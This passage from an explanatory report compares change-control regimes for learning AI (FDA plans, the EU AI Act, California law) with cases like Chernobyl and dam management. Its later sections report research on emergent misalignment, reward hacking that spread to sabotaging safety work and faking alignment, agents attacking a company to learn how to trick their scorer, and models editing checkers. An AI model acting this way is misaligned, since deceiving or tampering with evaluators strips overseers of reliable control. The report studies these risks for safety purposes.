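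This approach works because people can read a temperature and have measured its effects. A neural network may have billions of weights, and nobody knows how to define the range of safe combinations. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore approves the kind of change a company may make to an AI medical device and the tests that each new version must pass.

### Change plans for medical AI

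The FDA normally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. In 2022 Congress gave the agency a way to deal with software that changes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A company can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. If the FDA authorises both, the company needs no new submission for changes that follow the plan.

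The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what such a plan should contain. One of its hypothetical examples is software that monitors intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the software to reduce false alarms.

The first part of the plan describes the modifications. The manufacturer might propose retraining the model on more data while keeping its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) within a set margin of the original. The plan also covers how often updates will happen, whether people or software will install them, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends that the plan include a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

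The second part, the modification protocol, covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test cases separate from the training data. If a new version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release that version. It may repeat the test if it finds that the failure had nothing to do with the planned change. Repeating the test is sensible if a file was corrupted, but a manufacturer in a hurry may accept such an explanation too readily.

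The third part, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. A similar assessment might have helped OpenAI in April 2025, when several changes that had each looked harmless combined to make ChatGPT sycophantic.

The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the latest version and the original. The comparison with the original catches slow declines. A holdout group kept on an old checkpoint can do the same. If the original alarm detects 90% of emergencies and no version may be more than 1 percentage point worse than the original, every version must detect at least 89%, however many updates follow.

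Even a good test becomes less reliable when a company uses it often. If an unacceptable version has a 5% chance of passing, and a company tests 20 unacceptable versions on separate sets of patients, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Reusing the same patients doesn't solve this, because developers gradually learn what scores well on them. A company that updates its device once a year can collect new test cases between updates, but a system with a five-hour training round, tested after every round, would reach 20 tests in about four days.

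| Device | Change a plan can cover | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care alarm | Fewer false alarms | Predicting instability before it starts |
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Working with more types of camera | Use by patients themselves |

In the intensive-care example, the manufacturer discovers by accident that its retrained model can predict an emergency. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the FDA has to review the claim, even though the new ability sounds like an improvement. A manufacturer generally also needs a new submission to change the plan. If it makes a significant change outside the plan without a new submission, the FDA can take legal action, including seizing the device.

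The FDA's 2025 revision of the same guidance keeps the three parts. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) report in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the revision also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still need a new submission. Rollback is a minor part of the 2024 version, where it appears in a list of questions for manufacturers to consider, "if applicable".

### Fibresolve's second version

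Fibresolve is a program that analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024, together with a plan for changing it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a second version developed under that plan. The original used only the scan, while the new version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. At least one author is affiliated with the manufacturer, IMVARIA.

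The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients. The plan required them to show that the new version was very unlikely to be more than 10 percentage points worse at either detecting the disease or ruling it out.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease correctly identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
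| Patients without it correctly identified | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Both ranges lie well above −10, so version 2 passed. They also include zero, so the study doesn't show that version 2 is better. The margin is generous for a program that finds 41% of cases, since it allows a true fall to about 31%. Version 2 also had to meet the original minimums of 30% for detecting the disease and 80% for ruling it out.

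The company kept version 1 in service as a fallback for patients whose lung capacity is unknown, as it was for 29 of the 300. This gives the company a working reference condition. But the process produced one planned change, about two years after authorisation, whereas Cursor described releasing new versions of Composer several times a day.

### Has the FDA cleared a device that keeps learning?

The FDA will consider plans in which software installs its own updates, and suggests that manufacturers limit the extent of those updates. But in November 2024 an FDA official said the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device, according to the trade news site Healthcare Dive. In October 2026, *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues) still described AI devices on the market as generally locked after authorisation. Continuously learning devices therefore have a legal route to market, but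 none is known to have used it.

Even ordinary change plans are rare. Only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, citing Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026, *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*). Dabek and colleagues could not identify what was holding manufacturers back. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that the FDA had authorised a device based on generative AI, the type that includes chatbots. In August the FDA (2026) invited comments on how to regulate such devices and monitor them after sale.

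Afdideh and colleagues point out that neither US nor EU rules specify which measurements should trigger an update or a rollback. Their software, AEGIS, decides separately whether to release a new version and whether the version in use has become unsafe. They tried it on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One new version had a sensitivity of 70.2%, down from the original's 72.3%. This was above the fixed minimum of 66%, but the drop was larger than the 1.5 points allowed, so AEGIS sent the new version for clinical review.

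In a more extreme trial, the researchers corrupted the data so badly that both the new version and the released one failed. Rollback wouldn't help then, so a hospital would need another way to watch its patients. The researchers created these failures to check the program's logic, so the trials don't show how often it would catch real ones. In a separate test, AEGIS always detected a real change of hospital when it had data from at least 500 patients. It can't yet detect a change in what the same symptoms mean.

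### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act addresses systems that continue to learn after sale. Its strictest duties cover high-risk systems, such as programs that screen job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Article 43(4) exempts changes that a system makes through learning if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the documents for the first assessment.

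Under Article 15, providers must also reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. For example, a hiring program that rejects most older applicants will collect little evidence of how well they would have done the job. If it retrains on the people the company hired, it may never correct this bias.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider must define its planned changes. A provider might write only that the model will retrain on user feedback, then argue that this covers every later version. That would make the exception for planned changes almost meaningless, so regulators will probably demand more detail. A proposed reform of EU medical device law would introduce change plans like the FDA's, but *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026) warns that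 manufacturers of innovative AI often can't foresee the changes they will need.

These high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review (2026) reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

General-purpose models, such as the LLMs behind chatbots and coding assistants, come under separate rules that began to apply in August 2025. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a developer's later training as part of the same model's life cycle, so a new checkpoint doesn't count as a new model. Developers of the most powerful models must assess those models' risks throughout that life cycle.

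If another company modifies the model, it generally takes on a provider's duties for the modified version only when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Retraining an assistant on one person's conversations would use far less. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed, since a short period of training can make a model much more willing to flatter or deceive.

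### State laws on frontier models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting the operations used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one.

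The law sets no numerical test for a substantial modification. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. This gives companies flexibility and lets the public read their rules. But a company that updates a model every few hours could judge each update too small to report, and the law sets no clear point at which small updates together count as a substantial modification.

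New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on published safety frameworks and incident reports. Neither state requires an official to approve a model before its release or before each update.

### The Chernobyl turbine test

Approval is only useful if the people who give it understand the risk. On 26 April 1986, staff at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine ran an experiment on a working reactor. If the plant lost outside power, its diesel generators would need time to start, and engineers wanted to know whether a turbine still spinning after its steam supply stopped could run the cooling pumps in the meantime.

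The plant also had to keep supplying electricity. The day before, the grid controller in Kiev had asked it to delay the shutdown, so the test took place about nine hours late, with the night shift in charge. The plan called for a reactor power of 700 to 1,000 megawatts of heat. Power fell to about 30, and the operators could raise it only to about 200. The planned range should have worked as a stopping rule, but they continued the test.

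By then, staff had disconnected the emergency core cooling system and blocked a signal that would have shut down the reactor when the turbine stopped. To keep the reactor running, they had also withdrawn more control rods than the rules allowed. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods began to move back in, but a flaw in their design briefly strengthened the nuclear reaction in the lower part of the core. Power surged, and explosions destroyed the reactor.

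*INSAG-7*, a 1992 report by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, revised the group's earlier account of the Chernobyl accident, which had mainly blamed the operators. The new report put more weight on the reactor's design and on poor safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry. It also concluded that disconnecting the emergency cooling system had not affected the outcome. The experiment had not received a proper nuclear safety review, partly because plant staff regarded it as an electrical test.

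An AI company could make a similar mistake by treating a new reward signal as a routine product change and leaving safety staff out of the decision. The control rods were supposed to make the reactor safe from any state, but they failed in the unusual state that the experiment had created. Rollback could also fail this way, so a developer who has tested it only on a healthy system can't be sure it will work in an emergency.

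### Adaptive plans in court

Staff at Chernobyl ignored the limits in their plan, but some US agencies have written adaptive management plans with no binding limits at all. In *Adaptive Management in the Courts* (2010), the law professors J. B. Ruhl and Robert Fischman reviewed federal cases about adaptive management plans and found that agencies often used a diluted version, which the professors called "a/m-lite". The agency promised to monitor the results and respond to problems, but didn't commit itself to any particular response. Judges generally accepted the idea of adaptive management but objected when an agency used it to put off decisions that the law required.

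*Natural Resources Defense Council v. Kempthorne* (2007) concerned the delta smelt, a threatened fish in California. Pumps that send water to farms and cities were killing the smelt. Under the government's plan, certain measurements would trigger a meeting of experts, who could recommend less pumping, but nobody had to follow the recommendation. The judge rejected the plan because it did not make any protective action reasonably certain. The temperature trigger at Glen Canyon had the same weakness in 2026 because officials could decline to release cold water.

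Agencies sometimes win in court. In *Theodore Roosevelt Conservation Partnership v. Salazar* (2010), a federal appeals court upheld the government's decision, based partly on adaptive management, to approve a Wyoming gas field.

Binding triggers also carry a risk, because the people who write them may choose the wrong measurement. In November 2024, for example, managers at Glen Canyon had good reason to move their temperature target upstream. A sensible compromise is to require the response while a trigger is in force and let managers change the trigger only through a separate, published decision.

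Another law professor, Holly Doremus, argued in *Adaptive Management as an Information Problem* (2011) that managers should use the method only when they lack important information, have a good chance of getting it in time, and can still change course afterwards. A private agent that retrains several times a day would often fail the second condition, since its one user would need months to find out whether an update had helped.

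### Reward Reports

Anyone who reviews a learning system needs to know what it is learning to do. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes that designers keep a running record of what a deployed system optimises. Most documents about AI models instead describe a finished model and its training data. In a Reward Report, the designers explain why they chose the system's goal, whom the system affects, how they will judge its performance and what would make them revise it. They update the report as the system changes and keep the earlier entries.

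For OpenAI's April 2025 update, an entry might have looked like this:

| Item | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Add users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward |
| Assumption | People approve of replies that help them |
| Main risk | People also approve of flattery |
| Check | How often the model corrects a false claim |
| Condition for withdrawal | Corrections fall by more than a set amount |

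Filling in the fourth line would have exposed the missing test.

The researchers wrote sample reports for a game-playing program, a film recommender, a traffic-control system and Meta's BlenderBot 3. No major AI company is known to have adopted the format for its own products.

A model that changes several times a day has too many checkpoints for staff to write a thoughtful entry on each, but they could write one whenever they changed the reward or the source of the training data, which happens much less often. Cursor, for example, could have written one entry when it decided to penalise broken tool calls and another when it made a change to stop Composer asking too many questions. But a company can describe a bad reward accurately and go on using it, so a Reward Report offers little protection unless someone who reads it has the power to stop the training.

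## Do small changes stay small in a learning AI agent?

A regulator can approve a range of drying temperatures because a powder that comes out well at 60 °C and 62 °C will almost certainly come out well at 61 °C. Most of the older safeguards depend on regularities like this. Operators also assumed that they would notice a slow drift, that the system would not interfere with their instruments, that they could distinguish the effects of their own changes from other effects, and that returning to the old settings would stop the harm. These assumptions sometimes failed in industrial plants and rivers. Researchers have tested several of them on language models.

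### Broad effects of narrow training

Nobody knows how to set SafeOpt's limit on the rate of change for an LLM, and some narrow changes to the training data have had very broad effects.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, including that it would harm people or wanted to take over the world. When training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general, researchers call it emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate of alarming answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had picked because the answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

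Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models. They trained each model on secure code as well as insecure code, so that they could subtract any harm from extra training in general. Only two of the 12, each with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both repeats. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, had to finish a sentence about what it would do to someone who betrayed its trust. The version trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code threatened the person with a gun.

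Relying on small steps is risky because the harm can appear late. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 learned 93% of the task in its first eight updates, from about 1,000 examples, with almost no effect on its general behaviour. Its behaviour then got much worse during the other 32 updates. An engineer who judged the danger from the first eight would have expected the rest to be harmless.

Stopping early and training in smaller steps both helped. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early could have avoided the problem with at least 90% of the task learned. Training GPT-4o with steps 3% of the usual size removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the new skill. But an agent that keeps learning from its users can't stop early, because it never reaches a point at which the task is finished.

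### When a model learns to cheat

Few companies would train a model to write insecure code, but reward hacking can arise in ordinary training, as it did at Cursor. In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported that it can also lead to other misbehaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes the study. After the researchers told models about the available tricks, the models learned to cheat on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training. They then also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to accept their developers' aims. The models were closed and Anthropic published few training details, so outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly.

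Jose and Stastny built an open version with Llama-3.3-70B and 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong. The model could pass only by a trick, such as ending the program before the tests ran. Afterwards they gave it unrelated scenarios. In one, the model worked at a trading firm that would give it a larger role if one more human manager broke the rules, and it had a chance to frame a colleague. Misalignment rose at about the time the model learned to cheat, and did not rise in runs where it never learned to.

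In other runs, Jose and Stastny told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but afterwards it was about as misaligned as models that had never learned to. A sentence or two in the prompt therefore greatly changed what the model learned from the same reward. Another team found no measurable benefit from this technique with other models, so developers can't rely on it.

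Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model the same belief in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as useful. The model then spoke well of reward hacking in interviews and even in debates. Yet after learning to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents, which is the opposite of what the interviews would have led one to expect.

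### Evidence that safe behaviour can last

Later training doesn't always undo earlier safety training. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) tested four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 144 tasks with simulated tools. In one task, a user asks for a larger dose of a diabetes drug without giving the amount. One model guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record, but after safety training it asked for the dose.

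Plaut then trained the safer models to be more helpful and measured how much of the safety gain survived:

persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

Suppose a model scores 2.4 out of 3 after safety training, 1.4 after helpfulness training and 2.24 after both in turn. The persistence is (2.24 − 1.4)/(2.4 − 1.4), or 84%, which was the actual average across the four models. Individual models ranged from 64% to slightly over 100%.

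This is encouraging for agents, because the tasks involved actions rather than refusals to answer. But the second stage was a single round of training on a fixed set of examples, not hundreds of rounds on live feedback. Plaut also could not rule out that the helpfulness training was weak. When he reversed the order, safety training removed nearly all the helpfulness gains, so earlier training does not always persist.

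The training method also affects how much behaviour changes. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, trained four models on maths and programming and measured 15 aspects of their behaviour, such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. Training by imitation shifted the scores by 5 percentage points on average, while reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers shifted them by 1.5. Even with imitation, about as many scores improved as worsened, but individual scores moved by as much as 26 points. A small average change can therefore look safe even when one important behaviour has changed a lot.

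Larger models can be safer in one setting and more dangerous in another. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models on simulated user feedback, using settings adapted from Williams and colleagues. Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in therapy-like conversations but more when they acted as a general chatbot giving advice. Most standard safety tests did not predict which models would become harmful.

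### Identical models can react differently to an update

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that even a perfect score on every test would not show how a model will respond to its next update. A model with two weights shows why. Suppose it multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*. Model 1 has *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, while model 2 has *a* = 10 and *b* = 0.1. Both return the input unchanged, so no test of their answers can tell them apart.

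Now suppose training pushes the output upwards. The push on each weight is proportional to the other weight. With an input of 1 and a step size of 0.01, the results are:

| | Weights before | Output before | Weights after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.01 and 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Model 2 | 10 and 0.1 | 1 | 10.001 and 0.2 | 2.00 |

The same update changes one model's output by 2% and doubles the other's. Bakman and colleagues also built LLMs that passed standard safety tests and became harmful after one update on harmless data. They trained those models to behave this way, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces such models. But good test results for one checkpoint don't guarantee that the next will be safe, so developers have to test each new one.

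### How small updates add up

Developers can limit how far each update moves a model. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, made this idea practical for neural networks. A common measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of log(new probability / old probability)

The average runs over the new model's replies. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

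Suppose a developer allows 0.01 nats per update. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an inequality that converts this into a limit on total variation, the largest possible change in the probability of any set of replies:

total variation ≤ √(KL/2) = √0.005 ≈ 0.07

For a given request, one update can therefore make a flattering reply at most 7 percentage points more likely. Two updates can add at most 14 points, and 15 updates at most 106. No probability can rise by more than 100 points, so after 15 updates, or three days at five updates a day, the summed limit no longer rules anything out.

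Updates in random directions would partly cancel out, but a faulty reward pushes them in the same direction every time. If each update encouraged one behaviour as much as the limit allows, that behaviour could go from 1% of replies to about half in ten updates.

A second limit, measured from a fixed early checkpoint, closes this gap. If every version must stay within 0.05 nats of that checkpoint, its total variation distance from it can't exceed √0.025, or about 0.16, whether the agent has been updated 15 times or 1,500 times.

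Elcock and colleagues tested a penalty on distance from the starting model during imitation training. At its strongest, the penalty cut the average shift from 4.7 points to 2.3. It also removed some improvements, because it discourages good and bad changes alike. A developer who wants the agent to keep learning will eventually have to replace the starting model as the reference point. That decision should be deliberate and based on tests, as it was when an EVOP committee moved the reference condition.

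A limit on average distance can still allow a serious change that affects few people. Suppose that for one request in 1,000, the probability of a harmful reply rises from 1% to 99%. The divergence for that request is about 4.5 nats, but the average over all requests is 0.0045 nats, less than half the allowance for a single update.

Researchers disagree about how well a model's distance from the original predicts forgetting. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that distance, measured on the new task, reliably predicted how much the model forgot of its other skills. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. But *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 across its models and tasks, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation. Distance is easy to measure and can serve as a warning, but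 it can't replace tests of behaviour.

The direction of the updates may give another warning. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that, in maths training, this direction changed much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean runs. Keeping updates close to the directions seen in clean runs delayed reward hacking. *Retrievable Gradients* (2026) prevents updates from accumulating by storing each document's update separately and temporarily applying only the relevant ones to each question. With ordinary continual training on the same documents, the model first improved and then got worse.

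*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a harmless case of a small change accumulating. While training the "Nerdy" personality it offered in ChatGPT, OpenAI unknowingly gave high rewards for metaphors about creatures. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, but the total still didn't look alarming. Use rose again with GPT-5.4. By then the Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of replies but two-thirds of the uses of "goblin", about 78 times the rate in other replies. The habit had also spread to replies without that personality, even though the reward applied only with it. No test score had fallen. Users and staff noticed the habit, but they might have missed a less comical one.

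### Agents that can affect their own scores

An agent that can write programs may be able to change the software that scores it, and training will reinforce any change that raises the score. People who manage ducks or reactors don't face this problem, because ducks can't edit a survey and a reactor gains nothing from a faulty thermometer. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a report that Greenblatt wrote with the evaluator METR on a security incident at OpenAI. The investigation found that the most common reason agents gave for joining an attack on another company was to learn how their scorer worked so that they could trick it.

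Researchers can measure this kind of cheating if they have a second score that the agent can't change. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026) describes a task in which a model can either solve a maths puzzle or alter the program that checks the answer. It reports how often the check passed and how often the answer was right, and the difference between the two rates shows how often the model cheated. A company with a live agent usually has only the pass rate.

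It can still plant tasks that have no honest solution. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used programming problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating or by writing a special case for the test. A factory manager can similarly check a laboratory by sending it a sample of known composition. The study also found that training a model to have a good character did not prevent it from learning to cheat when it later trained on tasks that rewarded cheating.

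An agent that talks to the people who rate it can influence their ratings even if it can't reach the scoring software. ChatGPT could raise its ratings by flattering users, and the simulated booking agent in Williams and colleagues' experiments could do so by talking customers out of their trips. The developer therefore needs some measurements that don't depend on what the agent tells anyone, such as whether the booking exists.

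### Rewards that nobody wrote

EVOP teams and dam managers tried to keep other changes from overlapping with their experiments. Besides any planned experiment, a language model may be learning from its use in ways its developer never intended. People publish the outputs they like, and the next model trains on text from the web, which can include those outputs. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) showed in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* that this selection works as a reward.

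The policy gradient formula weights each output by its reward. If every output that people keep gets a reward of 1 and every other output gets 0, the discarded outputs drop out, and the gradient points in the same direction as in ordinary training to imitate the kept ones. Corrêa and colleagues proved that this also holds, with suitable weights, when the data include outputs from earlier models. A company can therefore run a slow form of reinforcement learning even if it freezes its model between releases and never defines a reward.

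To see how strong the effect could be, the researchers gave a small model 1,000 puzzles in each of three areas: stacking blocks, planning the work of Mars rovers and pushing boxes through a maze. A program kept the correct solutions, choosing the shortest if there were several, and the next model was trained on them. After five generations, the model solved about three times as many block and box puzzles as at the start and five times as many rover puzzles. Later models also found longer plans, so they had learned more than how to format their answers.

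Choosing replies with a checking program is much more reliable than choosing them by what the public shares. Suppose a chatbot gives blunt and flattering advice equally often, and people share 20% of the blunt replies and 30% of the flattering ones. If each new model copies the mix that people shared, flattery makes up 60% of replies after one generation and 88% after five. Real training data also contain a lot of other text, so the effect would be slower, and nobody has measured it on the open web. But a developer who trained against flattery would be working against the reward created by sharing, which appears in none of the developer's documents.

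This also makes experiments harder to interpret. If a new model is more flattering than the last one, the cause could be the planned change in the reward or the old outputs that people happened to share, which ended up in the training data. To tell which, a developer has to record where the training data came from and train a comparison model without those outputs.

### What rollback can't undo

After a plant returns to its old temperature, the next batch is normally as good as before. Restoring an agent's old weights may also correct its next action, but it doesn't bring back the files the agent deleted or unsend its emails. A backup can recover the files, but the only protection against irreversible actions is to check them before they happen.

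The faulty version may also have passed its behavior on to other models. Companies often train one model on another's outputs, and Khalifa and colleagues found that if as little as 1% of such data contained reward hacking, the new model learned it. The reward hacking then reappeared and increased during later reinforcement learning. In a set of 10,000 examples, 1% is only 100, and restoring the first model's weights would not remove those examples from the data.

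References to goblins persisted in OpenAI's models in this way. The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of the creatures became rarer in GPT-5.4. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and many of its training examples contained goblins and gremlins. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding agent's prompt to suppress these mentions.

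A filter can find the word "goblin", but it would have much more trouble detecting a slight tendency to agree with users. A safer practice is to label every stored output with the checkpoint that produced it. If that checkpoint turns out to be faulty, the developer can remove everything it wrote from the training data. This doesn't remove outputs that users have already published. The developer also has to correct the reward before the restored model resumes learning, or the same fault will probably come back.

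### The cases compared

The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence for each case. For the AI systems, they reflect only the safeguards the developers have described.

| Case | Do small changes have small effects? | Would slow drift show? | Are measurements out of the system's reach? | Are other changes kept apart? | Does going back stop the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVOP in plants | Usually | If defects show quickly | Yes | Partly | For future batches |
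| Mallard hunting | Probably | Yes, but not its cause | Yes | No | Slowly |
| Glen Canyon Dam | Not always | Partly | Yes | Partly | Not if bass settle |
| Website A/B tests | Usually | With a holdout | Mostly | Yes, by randomising | Usually |
| BCOOLER | Within tested limits | Yes, on alternate days | Mostly | Yes, by alternating | After a delay |
| Cursor's Composer | Unclear | No holdout described | No | In A/B tests | For future code |
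| ChatGPT, April 2025 | No | Partly | No | No | For future replies |
| OpenClaw-RL | Unclear | No check described | No | No | For future actions |
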